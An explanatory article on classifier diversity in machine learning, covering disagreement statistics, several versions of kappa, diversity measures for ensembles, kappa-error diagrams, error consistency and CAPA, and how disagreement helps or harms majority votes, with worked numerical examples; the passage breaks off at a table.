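# Classifier diversity, disagreement statistics and generalisation

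## What is compared when classifiers are said to be diverse

Classifier diversity refers to the ways classification models differ in their answers or mistakes. A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as cat, dog or rabbit for a photograph, or healthy or ill for a chest X-ray. Disagreement statistics measure these differences, mostly as a share of examples. Developers use them to decide which models are worth combining into one system. Researchers also use them to estimate how often a model errs on unlabelled data, and one disputed proposal is to use them to rate how well a single model performs on new data.

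Classifier diversity has never had one agreed definition. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) studied ten statistics in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* and observed that no strict definition existed. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, referred to dozens of proposed measures for classification. These measures all describe the outputs of several models, but elsewhere in machine learning "diversity" can also refer to the outputs of one model or to a dataset. A high value of one kind of diversity need not go with a high value of another.

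### Test error, the generalisation gap and majority votes

Developers fit a classifier to training data, which consists of examples with their true labels. An Oregon State University text gives the example of 1,000 images of handwritten digits, each labelled from 0 to 9. The training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its mistakes on those images. The training error is the share of training examples that the model still gets wrong.

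A low training error is weak evidence that a model will classify new images correctly, because the model can overfit, meaning it fits accidental features of its training examples. Boston University's course page *Generalization* illustrates this with ten noisy points. A sufficiently flexible curve passes through all ten exactly but swings wildly between them, so it is a poor guide to where an eleventh would fall. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and use them only to check the model. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, treats such test data as the gold standard for this purpose. The test error is the share of test examples that a classifier gets wrong, and the generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A model that gets 5% of its training examples and 12% of its test examples wrong has a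 gap of 7 percentage points.

"Generalises well" can mean that a model has a low test error or that the gap between its training and test errors is small. A model that errs on 40% of both the training data and the test data has no gap but a high test error. For a network that makes no mistakes on its training data, the gap equals the test error. Both measures rely on the assumption, which Boston University calls a contract, that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. A new sensor or a new population of patients breaks this assumption, a change usually called distribution shift.

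An ensemble is a group of classifiers with one combined output. Older papers also call this a committee of learners or a multiple classifier system. When the members output labels, the ensemble usually takes a majority vote and outputs the label with the most votes. Identical members would output the same labels, so developers have to make them differ. Bagging trains each member on a different random sample of the training data. Boosting trains the members one after another and gives extra weight to examples that earlier members got wrong. Wood and colleagues note that for deep neural networks, a different random starting point is often enough.

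### Ten photographs, two models

Suppose a test set consists of ten photographs, and two models, A and B, have labelled all of them. The data are invented.

| Photograph | True label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat |
| 3 | cat | dog | cat |
| 4 | cat | dog | dog |
| 5 | dog | dog | dog |
| 6 | dog | dog | dog |
| 7 | dog | dog | rabbit |
| 8 | rabbit | rabbit | rabbit |
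| 9 | rabbit | dog | cat |
| 10 | rabbit | dog | dog |

Model A is wrong on photographs 3, 4, 9 and 10, and model B on photographs 4, 7, 9 and 10. Both have a test error of 40%, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

The models give different labels to photographs 3, 7 and 9, so their disagreement rate is 3 in 10. This rate doesn't depend on whether either model is right. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines disagreement in this sense and lists churn, jitter and Hamming prediction differences as other names for it.

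Ensemble researchers have usually cared more about mistakes. Wood and colleagues quote a much-used formulation by Thomas Dietterich from 2000: "Two classifiers are diverse if they make different errors on new data points." One way to turn this into a number is to count the examples on which exactly one of the two models is right. Here those are photographs 3 and 7, so the correctness disagreement is 2 in 10. Photograph 9 drops out, since both models are wrong about it. (Dietterich's sentence leaves that case open. A dog and a cat are different errors in one sense, but the two models have failed on the same rabbit.)

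The word "disagreement" is used for two different quantities. Kuncheva and Whitaker first replace every label with a mark for correct or incorrect. They call these marks "oracle" outputs, because producing them requires knowing the right answers. Their "disagreement measure" is the share of examples on which one classifier is correct and the other is not. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues counts every example on which the two labels differ, so the same pair of classifiers can disagree on 2 in 10 examples under the first definition and 3 in 10 under the second. With only two classes the quantities are equal, because two classifiers that are both wrong must have given the same label. With three or more classes, the survey's disagreement rate can be larger, so a reader has to check which quantity an author means.

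A different kind of diversity appears within a single column. Model A labels seven photographs as dogs, two as cats and one as a rabbit. Model B labels four as dogs, four as cats and two as rabbits. B spreads its labels more evenly over the classes, although it makes just as many mistakes. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) introduced the word "dispersity" to mean that the predicted classes are diverse and well distributed. A plainer term is prediction spread. Researchers measure it because a model on unfamiliar data may overpredict a few classes and neglect the rest. A later paper on the same idea, *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025), mostly uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each class, which carry more detail than the final labels.

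Prediction spread and disagreement between models are easy to confuse because both involve a variety of labels, but models can have either without the other. Two copies of model B never disagree, even though each has a fairly even spread. A model that labels every photograph "cat" and a model that labels every photograph "dog" always disagree, even though neither has any spread.

Finally, "diverse" can describe the test data, which one can judge without looking at either model. One can count the labels, here four cats, three dogs and three rabbits, or compare the pictures themselves. Ten photographs of three pets in the same living room vary much less than ten photographs of different animals in different places, even if the labels are identical. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors often leave the term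 undefined. It cites a taxonomy with five definitions: the content of the data, the place of collection, the domain (the type of image or text), the demographics of the people in the data, and the background of the annotators. *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (2024) similarly criticises dataset curators for using words such as diversity without clear definitions or validation.

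Variety in the data affects the spread of a model's predictions. A perfect model would label this set as four cats, three dogs and three rabbits, but its predictions would have no spread on a test set of only cats. A narrow spread can therefore come from a poor model or from a uniform test set.

### Labels and models required

The four kinds of diversity make different demands on whoever wants to measure them.

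| What is measured | Value in the example | Models needed | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 3 in 10 | at least two | no |
| Correctness disagreement | 2 in 10 | at least two | yes |
| Prediction spread | A: 7, 2, 1; B: 4, 4, 2 | one | no |
| Variety of the test data | 4, 3, 3 | none | for the mix of labels, yes; for the content, no |

True labels are often expensive. Deng and colleagues give the example of autonomous driving, where labelling data from every setting a model encounters, such as night-time scenes, rain and unusual traffic patterns, would cost too much. Without the true-label column of the photograph table, we could still calculate the disagreement rate and both prediction spreads, but not the two test errors or the correctness disagreement.

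The "none" in the last row needs a small qualification. Several measures of image variety use a ready-made network to produce a numerical description of each picture. That network is used only to measure the pictures, and replacing models A and B would not change the result. Other measures need only a rule for how similar two pictures are, which can be applied directly to the pixels.

For more than two models, the simplest extension is to compute the statistic for every pair and take the average, as Kuncheva and Whitaker do for their pairwise measures. The average can hide large differences between pairs. For example, a group of five models may contain four near-copies and one outlier.

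### Three uses

The oldest use is choosing models to combine. A developer with a large pool of classifiers wants a smaller group whose members do not all fail together. Kuncheva and Whitaker describe a method by Giorgio Giacinto and Fabio Roli, who calculated the share of examples that both classifiers in each pair got wrong, then selected the least related classifiers. Models A and B both got photographs 4, 9 and 10 wrong, so their share is 3 in 10. *Unsupervised encoding selection through ensemble pruning for biomedical classification* applies another approach, which plots each pair by its average error and its kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for the agreement expected by chance, and uses the plot to prune the pool. The attractive pairs have both low error and low agreement. In such work the developer normally has some labelled data and can therefore calculate statistics about mistakes.

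Researchers who want to estimate a model's error without labels have to work from the models' outputs. They can't use correctness disagreement, because computing it requires labels, and with labels they could compute the test error directly. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) train the same network architecture twice on the same data, with a different random element in each run, and use the two copies' disagreement rate on unlabelled examples to estimate their test error. Deng and colleagues instead use a single model's prediction spread and confidence. They distinguish estimating one model's accuracy on several unlabelled test sets from ranking several models on one such set.

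The remaining use is to rate how well a single model can generalise, but published interpretations of kappa for this purpose conflict. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *A practical generalization metric for deep networks benchmarking*, took a high kappa as a sign that "the model has low diversity, and consequently, a low generalization capacity". In the journal version, Huang, Yu and Zhang (2025) kept the link between diversity and generalisation but took a high kappa to mean high diversity.

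Agreement is always between two sets of outputs, so anyone who reports agreement or disagreement for a single model has to specify what its labels are compared with. Comparing them with the true labels measures the model's performance, while comparing them with another model's labels gives a result that depends equally on both models.

### Why the direction is not obvious

Even with the comparison fixed, it is unclear whether more disagreement is better. Suppose a developer adds a third model to A and B and takes a majority vote. On photograph 3, A's label is dog and B's is cat, so the vote is correct if the third model's label is also cat. The same can happen on photograph 7. On photographs 4 and 10, A and B both give the wrong label, dog, so the vote is wrong whatever the third label is. The third model can therefore correct a mistake only when A and B disagree, and even then not always.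 On photograph 9, A and B give different wrong labels, so a correct third label only produces a three-way tie.

For someone estimating error, the same disagreements are evidence of mistakes. Each photograph has one true label, so whenever two models differ, at least one of them is wrong. The three disagreements between A and B therefore prove that the models made at least three mistakes in total. They actually made eight, including those on photographs 4 and 10, which comparing their answers doesn't reveal because both models gave the same wrong label.

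The test error doesn't determine the amount of disagreement either. Jiang and colleagues point out that two models with the same test error can disagree on anything from none of the examples to twice that error. If models A and B were each wrong on four photographs, they would never disagree if they made exactly the same mistakes, but would disagree on eight photographs if their mistakes were all on different ones.

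The reverse inference is equally unreliable, because pairs of models with the same disagreement rate can have very different test errors. Two copies of a perfect classifier have a disagreement rate of zero, and so do two copies of the model that labels everything cat, which is wrong on six of the ten photographs. Pairing that model with the one that labels everything dog raises the disagreement rate to its maximum, with test errors of 60% and 70%. Wood and colleagues accordingly reject the common advice to maximise diversity in an ensemble, because making models differ for its own sake makes them less accurate.

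## How disagreement is measured and corrected for chance

Two accurate models agree on most examples because both are usually right. A raw count of disagreements therefore reflects accuracy as well as diversity, and researchers have borrowed or invented many statistics to separate the two. The ten measures that Kuncheva and Whitaker catalogued all use marks of whether each prediction was right or wrong. For two models, these marks fit into a table with four cells. In this invented case, models X and Y have each classified 100 examples.

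| | Model Y right | Model Y wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model X right** | a = 60 | b = 20 |
| **Model X wrong** | c = 10 | d = 10 |

Model X is 80% accurate and model Y is 70% accurate. Their mean accuracy, p, is 0.75 and their mean error, e, is 0.25.

### Four measures for a pair of models

The correctness disagreement is (b + c)/N, where N is the number of examples, and it is 0.30 here. Skalak used it in 1996 to compare a base classifier with a complementary one, and Ho used it in 1998 to study forests of decision trees. Giacinto and Roli's double-fault measure is d/N, the share of examples that both models get wrong, which is 0.10 here.

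The models make b + c + 2d mistakes in total, so the disagreement plus twice the double fault always equals 2e. In the example, 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50.

The other two pairwise measures describe association, meaning how far the correctness of one model predicts the correctness of the other. Both contain the quantity ad − bc, which is zero when the models' mistakes are statistically independent. Yule's Q, from 1900, is

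Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) = (600 − 200) / (600 + 200) = 0.50

The correlation coefficient has the same numerator but a different denominator:

ρ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] = 400 / 1,833 = 0.22

Kuncheva and Whitaker took it from a 1973 textbook by Sneath and Sokal on numerical taxonomy, the classification of organisms by measured similarity. Q and ρ both lie between −1 and 1 and always have the same sign. Q is at least as far from zero as ρ. Positive values mean that the models tend to be right on the same examples, so lower values mean more diversity.

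Kuncheva and Whitaker recommended Q, largely because it is easy to calculate and equals zero for independent models. But it has a serious drawback for accurate models. Suppose two models each make one mistake on the same 100 examples, and the mistakes are on different examples. Then d = 0 and Q = −1, its lowest possible value, while ρ is only −0.01. The correlation describes these models better, because independent models with 99% accuracy would share a mistake only about once in 10,000 examples.

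### Six measures for a whole group

The remaining measures apply directly to a group of L models. For each example, let r be the number of models that are right.

The Kohavi-Wolpert variance is the average of r(L − r)/L² over all examples. Kohavi and Wolpert derived the original variance in 1996 to describe how one learning algorithm's predictions vary with its training data. Kuncheva and Whitaker applied the idea to the correctness marks of an ensemble's members. Models X and Y split on 30 of the 100 examples, and each split contributes 1/4, so their variance is 0.075.

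Kappa comes from studies of human raters, such as several people coding the same questionnaire answers. The version for groups, which Kuncheva and Whitaker took from a 1981 textbook by Fleiss, is

kappa = 1 − [average of r(L − r)] / [L(L − 1)p(1 − p)]

For X and Y this is 1 − 0.30/0.375 = 0.20.

The entropy measure, from Cunningham and Carney in 2000, depends on the size of the minority on each example. It is 0 when the members are all right or all wrong on every example, and 1 when they split as evenly as possible on every example. Unlike entropy in information theory, the formula in Kuncheva and Whitaker's catalogue contains no logarithm. For two models it equals the disagreement, 0.30.

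The difficulty measure, which goes back to Hansen and Salamon in 1990, is the variance across examples of the share of members that are right. A high value means that members tend to get the same examples right and the same ones wrong, so the group has little diversity. Kuncheva and Whitaker illustrated this with seven models, each 60% accurate on 100 examples. The difficulty was 0.240 for identical models, 0.034 for independent ones and 0.004 for models that tended to fail on different examples.

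Partridge and Krzanowski proposed the last two measures in a 1997 paper on software diversity. Generalised diversity is 1 − p(2)/p(1), where p(1) is the probability that a randomly chosen member fails on a random example and p(2) is the probability that two randomly chosen members both fail on it. For X and Y it is 1 − 0.10/0.25 = 0.60. Coincident failure diversity averages a score over the examples that at least one member gets wrong. The score ranges from 1, if only one member fails, down to 0, if all of them fail. X and Y have 40 such examples, and exactly one model fails on 30 of them, so the value is 30/40 = 0.75.

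| Measure | Value for X and Y | Direction of greater diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness disagreement | 0.30 | higher |
| Double fault | 0.10 | lower |
| Q | 0.50 | lower |
| Correlation | 0.22 | lower |
| Kohavi-Wolpert variance | 0.075 | higher |
| Kappa, group formula | 0.20 | lower |
| Entropy measure | 0.30 | higher |
| Difficulty | 0.11 | lower |
| Generalised diversity | 0.60 | higher |
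| Coincident failure diversity | 0.75 | higher |

Most of these values would stay the same if every right answer became wrong and every wrong answer right. Such a swap turns X and Y into poor models with accuracies of 20% and 30%, yet their disagreement is still 0.30 and their kappa still 0.20. Only the double fault and Partridge and Krzanowski's two measures distinguish shared successes from shared failures. (Kuncheva and Whitaker list difficulty as a fourth exception, but a variance doesn't change when each share r/L becomes 1 − r/L.)

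### Why several measures carry the same information

Although different researchers proposed these measures, some are the same quantity on a different scale. Take an example on which r of the L members are right. Each right member disagrees with each wrong one, so r(L − r) pairs disagree, out of L(L − 1)/2 pairs in total. Averaging over the examples gives

mean disagreement = average of 2r(L − r) / [L(L − 1)]

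The Kohavi-Wolpert variance is the average of r(L − r)/L². Dividing one by the other cancels r(L − r) and leaves a constant:

variance = (L − 1)/(2L) × mean disagreement

For two models the constant is 1/4, which turns 0.30 into 0.075. Reporting both measures for the same ensemble adds nothing.

The same substitution simplifies the group formula for kappa. The average of r(L − r) is L(L − 1)/2 times the mean disagreement, so L(L − 1) cancels:

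kappa = 1 − mean disagreement / [2p(1 − p)]

The denominator, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that exactly one of two independent models is right when each is right with probability p. Kappa therefore compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance at the same mean accuracy.

The variance of all the correctness marks taken together is p(1 − p). It is the sum of the Kohavi-Wolpert variance, which is the variation among members on the same example, and the difficulty, which is the variation between examples. For X and Y, these are 0.075 and 0.1125, which add up to 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

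In *An analysis of diversity measures*, Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006) rewrote six of the measures (disagreement, double fault, Kohavi-Wolpert variance, kappa, generalised diversity and difficulty) so that each depends on the data only through the mean accuracy and one other quantity. That quantity is the number of members that are wrong on each example, squared and then summed over the examples. For X and Y the sum is 30 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 70. All six measures therefore give the same ranking of ensembles that have the same size and mean accuracy and are tested on the same data. They all reach their most diverse value when the same number of members are wrong on every example.

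The rankings can differ when mean accuracy varies. For example, another pair of models might both be right on 90 examples, each be wrong on a different five, and never be wrong together. Their disagreement of 0.10 ranks them as less diverse than X and Y, but their double fault of 0 and kappa of −0.05 rank them as more diverse.

### Three formulas called kappa

Authors use the name kappa for formulas that give slightly different results. The usual template is

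kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. X and Y are both right or both wrong on 70 examples, so their observed agreement is 0.70. In the version that Cohen published in 1960, each model keeps its own accuracy. Chance agreement is then 0.8 × 0.7 for being right together plus 0.2 × 0.3 for being wrong together, or 0.62, and kappa is 0.08/0.38 = 0.211. In terms of the four cells,

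Cohen's kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)] = 800 / 3,800 = 0.211

Kuncheva and Whitaker's equation 17, which they attribute to Fleiss, pairs the totals differently:

pairwise formula = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(c + d) + (a + c)(b + d)] = 800 / 3,700 = 0.216

*Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) reprinted this second denominator for ensembles of deep networks. *A Bound on Kappa-Error Diagrams for Analysis of Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva, 2013) used Cohen's denominator instead.

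The group formula gives 0.200 because it replaces the two accuracies with their mean. Chance agreement becomes 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and kappa is 0.075/0.375 = 0.200. All three formulas give the same value when the two models are equally accurate. The differences hardly matter for X and Y, but they matter more for a strong model paired with a weak one. Two independent models with accuracies of 90% and 50% have a kappa of exactly 0 under Cohen's formula and equation 17, but −0.19 under the group formula, entirely because their accuracies differ.

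In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) preferred Cohen's approach to chance agreement for this reason. They also considered Scott's pi (1955), which assumes a common distribution for both raters and is identical to the group formula when computed on correctness marks for two models. Their example compares a pair of models with accuracies of 20% and 80% to a pair with 50% each, and assumes that both pairs agree on half the examples. The unequal pair cannot agree that often, since a model that is right 80 times and one that is right 20 times must differ on at least 60 of 100 examples. The argument still holds if both pairs agree on 40%, which is possible. Scott's pi is then −0.20 for both, while Cohen's kappa is 0.12 for the unequal pair and −0.20 for the equal one. Only Cohen's kappa gives a higher score to the unequal pair, which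 agrees as often as its accuracies allow.

### How accuracy limits disagreement

Since kappa depends on accuracy, the same disagreement can indicate very similar or very different models. Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 10% of the examples. If both have an accuracy of 60%, chance would produce a disagreement of 48%. The actual disagreement is much lower because the models make mostly the same mistakes, and kappa is 0.79. If both have an accuracy of 95%, chance would produce a disagreement of 9.5%, slightly less than the actual 10%, and kappa is −0.05.

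The 95% models could not disagree more than this, because two models with the same error e below one half can disagree on correctness at most 2e of the time. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) states that for unequal accuracies p₁ and p₂, agreement on correctness is at least |p₁ + p₂ − 1| and at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. For X and Y these limits are 0.50 and 0.90, so their disagreement must be between 0.10 and 0.50.

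The disagreement and twice the double fault add up to 2e, so generalised diversity equals the disagreement divided by its maximum, 2e. For X and Y, the disagreement is 0.30 out of a possible 0.50, so their generalised diversity is 60%.

Kappa has a limit too. Kuncheva rewrote Cohen's formula in terms of the mean error:

kappa = 1 − 2N(b + c) / [4N²e(1 − e) + (b − c)²]

For a fixed error e and a fixed number of disagreements, kappa is lowest when the models are equally accurate (b = c). If disagreement is also as high as possible, kappa reaches its minimum of −e/(1 − e), for errors up to one half. The table shows how quickly the possible diversity shrinks as the error falls.

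| Accuracy of both models | Disagreement expected by chance | Largest possible disagreement | Kappa at a disagreement of 0.10 | Lowest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.67 |
| 75% | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.73 | −0.33 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.11 |
| 95% | 0.095 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Correcting for chance removes only part of accuracy's influence on kappa. A kappa of zero means independent mistakes at any accuracy, but two good models cannot reach the kappa of −0.3 that is possible for two mediocre ones. Searching a pool for the lowest kappa therefore tends to find weak models.

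Kappa is also unstable at high accuracy, because its denominator becomes small. If two models each make five mistakes on 100 examples, kappa is −0.05 when they share none of them, 0.16 when they share one and 0.37 when they share two, so a single example can move it by about 0.2. Geirhos and colleagues found the same instability in simulations and used them to work out which values independent observers would produce by chance. They also warned that many publications still use Cohen's original confidence interval, which later statisticians showed to be wrong.

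### Kappa on labels and kappa on correctness

Kappa can also be calculated from the predicted labels, without knowing which are correct. Observed agreement is then the share of examples that both models label the same. Chance agreement is the product of the two models' shares of predictions in each class, summed over the classes. Margineantu and Dietterich (1997) used this version in *Pruning Adaptive Boosting* because all reasonable classifiers agree often when one class is much more common than the others. If two models each labelled a random 95% of patients healthy, they would agree on 90.5% of patients, but their kappa would be zero.

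Models A and B give the same label to seven of the ten photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits. Model A labels 0.7 of the photographs dog, 0.2 cat and 0.1 rabbit, and model B labels 0.4 dog, 0.4 cat and 0.2 rabbit. Chance agreement is therefore 0.28 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.38, and kappa on labels is 0.32/0.62 = 0.52. The models agree on correctness eight times, because they give photograph 9 different labels but are both wrong. Both models are 60% accurate, so chance agreement on correctness is 0.52 and kappa is 0.28/0.48 = 0.58.

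The two versions of kappa differ most in what zero means. Suppose two models each have 90% accuracy on two equally common classes and make independent mistakes. Kappa on correctness is then 0, but kappa on labels is 0.64, because both models mostly predict the true labels and so agree far more often than random labelling would. A reader who mistook 0.64 for kappa on correctness would think the models lacked diversity, although their mistakes coincide no more often than expected by chance.

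Some papers mix up the versions of kappa. Liu and colleagues describe kappa as a calculation on class labels, but their formula uses only counts of right and wrong predictions. The two kappas can differ even with two classes, where disagreement in labels equals disagreement in correctness, because their chance terms can differ.

### The kappa-error diagram

Margineantu and Dietterich wanted to discard members of large boosted ensembles without losing much accuracy. They plotted each pair of members as a point, with kappa on the horizontal axis and the pair's average error on the vertical axis. An ensemble of 50 models produces 1,225 points. The desirable pairs lie near the lower left, where kappa and average error are both low.

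On one artificial dataset, the boosted decision trees formed a diagonal cloud, with accurate but very similar pairs at the lower right and less accurate pairs that differed more at the upper left. Bagged trees formed a much tighter cluster, as expected of models trained on samples from the same distribution. Margineantu and Dietterich used the diagram for one of their pruning methods, which keeps the models on the edge of the cloud. Another of their methods takes the pairs with the lowest kappa. Margineantu and Dietterich measured both kappa and error on the training data, so their diagrams do not directly show how the models differ on new examples. Kuncheva and Whitaker report that Dietterich used such diagrams again in 2000, also with kappa on labels, to compare methods of building ensembles.

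The diagonal shape, usually taken as a trade-off between accuracy and diversity, is partly arithmetic. No pair can reach the lower-left corner, with zero error and a kappa of −1, because two perfect models make identical predictions. When kappa is computed on whether each prediction is correct, Kuncheva's minimum of −e/(1 − e) limits how close a pair can come to that corner. Two models reach the minimum only if they have the same error rate e and are never wrong on the same example.

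Kuncheva then plotted five ensemble methods on 31 datasets and found that the clouds of points usually lay far from this limit. The arithmetic therefore does not fully explain the trade-off in real ensembles, and something about how the models learn must also lead them to make the same mistakes. Kuncheva thought pairs on the limit were unlikely in real data and hard to construct deliberately. *Unsupervised encoding selection through ensemble pruning for biomedical classification* includes a theoretical boundary in its kappa-error diagrams, so readers can see how much of the empty space is attainable.

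### Error consistency and CAPA

Newer measures apply the same correction outside ensemble building. Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. They defined error consistency as Cohen's kappa calculated on whether each response is correct, which gives 0.211 for models X and Y. The measure works for any two "decision makers" that respond to the same items, including a network and a person.

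Their comparison used answers from people and 16 standard networks, which sorted altered images into 16 categories. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The paper concludes that people and networks probably use very different strategies. It adds that similar mistakes are necessary for a shared strategy but do not prove one.

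Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, as on photograph 9. It also reduces each model's probabilities to a single answer, which loses information. Goel and colleagues considered both to be flaws for multiple-choice tests. They developed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to compare language models that grade or help train one another. CAPA keeps the kappa formula but redefines observed and chance agreement.

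For observed agreement, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each answer option, add up the products for each question, and average over the questions. The result is the probability that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement depends on m₁ and m₂, the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. With k options per question, it is

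m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (k − 1)

Dividing by k − 1 assumes that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. Kappa on labels would use each model's overall shares of A, B and C answers, but Goel and colleagues avoided this because the order of options in a multiple-choice question is arbitrary. Calculating m₁ and m₂ requires the correct answers, although calculating observed agreement does not.

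When only final answers are available, CAPA assigns probability 1 to each chosen option. For models A and B on the ten photographs, observed agreement is 0.70 and chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/2 = 0.44, so CAPA is 0.46. This is lower than the error consistency of 0.58, mainly because photograph 9 now counts as a disagreement. With two options and no probabilities, CAPA and error consistency are identical.

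Goel and colleagues illustrate the effect of using probabilities with two questions, each with options A and B. One model gives A a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answers are A and then B, so both models choose A both times and are right once and wrong once. Error consistency is 1. Under CAPA, observed agreement is 0.61 and chance agreement is about 0.505, which gives a score of 0.21. They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0 on the labels, but since both models always choose A, observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

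Goel and colleagues regard the error consistency of 1 as an overestimate, but whether it is depends on how people use the models. If a system acts only on each model's most likely answer, these two behave identically on both questions. CAPA is more appropriate when models sample their answers, or when their confidence matters. However, a model's CAPA can be 0 even with an exact copy of itself. If every question has two options and both copies give the correct one a probability of 0.8, observed and chance agreement are both 0.68. The copies' most likely answers are always the same, but if their answers were sampled independently, their mistakes would coincide only by chance.

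## When disagreement helps or harms a majority vote

A majority vote corrects a member's mistake only if most members avoid it. Suppose three models choose between two classes, and each is right on 60% of examples. If their mistakes are statistically independent, all three are right on 0.6³ = 21.6% of examples and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The vote is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 64.8%. Five independent models would reach 68.3%, and 101 would reach about 98%.

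The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as a cancellation of errors and stresses that it happens only if the members do better than chance and their errors are uncorrelated. If each of the three models were right only 40% of the time, voting would lower the accuracy to 35.2%.

### Dependent voters

Models that learn from similar data rarely make independent mistakes. *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles* (Brown and Kuncheva, 2010) works through the best and worst cases for three voters that are each 60% accurate. In the best case, the "pattern of success", exactly two voters are right on 90% of the examples and all three are wrong on the other 10%, so the vote is 90% accurate. In the worst case, the "pattern of failure", all three are right on 40% of the examples and only one is right on the other 60%, so the vote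 is 40% accurate, which is worse than any of its members.

The correlation between two voters' mistakes is −0.25 in the pattern of success and 0.17 in the pattern of failure. Three identical voters have a correlation of 1, but their vote is still 60% accurate. Complete dependence therefore makes the vote no better or worse than a single voter, while partial positive dependence can make it worse. In Kuncheva and Whitaker's simulations, too, every ensemble that did worse than its best member consisted of positively related but not identical classifiers.

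Disagreement can raise the error of a majority vote only up to a limit. For an odd number of voters L with mean error e, Brown and Kuncheva's formula for the pattern of failure gives a vote error of 2L/(L + 1) × e. This is 1.5 times the mean error for three voters and approaches twice the mean error as L grows.

### Why averaging numbers is simpler

Disagreement has a much simpler effect when models predict numbers and the ensemble takes their average. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation for squared errors, now known as the ambiguity decomposition:

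ensemble error = mean member error − spread of the members around their average

Suppose the true value is 10 and three models predict 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, with a mean of 7. Their average prediction is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The squared distances of the three predictions from 11 are 9, 0 and 9, with a mean of 6. Subtracting this 6 from the models' mean squared error of 7 gives 1, the squared error of the average prediction.

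This always works because each member's error is the sum of two differences, its prediction minus the average prediction and the average prediction minus the truth. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, which vanishes when averaged over the members because their deviations from their average add up to zero. The spread is never negative, so the ensemble's squared error can't exceed the mean of its members' squared errors. The spread can be calculated without the true values. If the truth in the example were 20 instead of 10, the mean member squared error would be 87 and the ensemble squared error 81, and the difference would still be 6.

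Krogh and Vedelsby wrote, "We want the networks to disagree!", but on the condition that the members' own errors do not increase. Their experiment shows how hard that condition is to meet. They trained five networks on 200 examples of a simple square wave, leaving some examples out for each network so that the training sets would differ. They hoped that the extra disagreement would outweigh the loss of training data. With 40 examples left out per network, the ensemble's error was the same as with none left out, and in other set-ups it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

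This result does not hold for majority votes. Suppose two models label a photograph "cat" and one labels it "dog". If the photograph shows a cat, the models' mean error is 1/3 and the vote's error is 0, so voting reduces the error by 1/3. If it shows a dog, the models' mean error is 2/3 and the vote's error is 1, so voting increases the error by 1/3. The labels, and therefore the disagreement, are the same in both cases.

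No other rule for combining the three labels would remove this dependence on the true label. When the true label changes from cat to dog, the mean member error rises by 1/3, but the error of a single combined answer can only stay the same or change by 1, so the difference between them must change. Wood and colleagues proved that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, an ensemble's gain over its average member always depends on the true label, whatever the combination rule.

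### Good and bad diversity

Brown and Kuncheva's solution was to separate disagreement on examples where the vote is right from disagreement where it is wrong. With two classes and an odd number of voters, the argument takes two steps. When the vote is right, the dissenters are the members that are wrong, so the mean member error equals the share of dissenters. The vote's error is 0, which is the mean member error minus that share. When the vote is wrong, the dissenters are the members that are right, so the mean member error is 1 minus their share. The vote's error is 1, which is the mean member error plus that share. Averaging over all examples gives

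majority error = mean member error − good diversity + bad diversity

Good diversity is the share of classifiers that disagree with the majority vote, averaged over all examples, with those the vote gets wrong scored as 0. Bad diversity is the same average, but with the examples the vote gets right scored as 0.

Brown and Kuncheva also explain the split in terms of wasted votes. When all three members are right, one correct vote is unnecessary, and when only one is right, its vote has no effect. An ensemble makes the most of its correct votes when its correct decisions have a narrow majority and its wrong decisions are unanimous, as in the pattern of success.

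The formula can fail when there are more than two classes. If three members label a photograph of a rabbit as dog, dog and cat, all three are wrong, so the mean member error and the vote's error are both 1. The formula would give 1 + 1/3 for the vote's error.

Kuncheva and Whitaker constructed a case in which disagreement is high but voting does harm. Three classifiers label 30 objects, and each is right on 18 of them. In the table, 1 means right and 0 means wrong, so 101 means only the second classifier is wrong.

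| Pattern | 111 | 101 | 011 | 001 | 110 | 100 | 010 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
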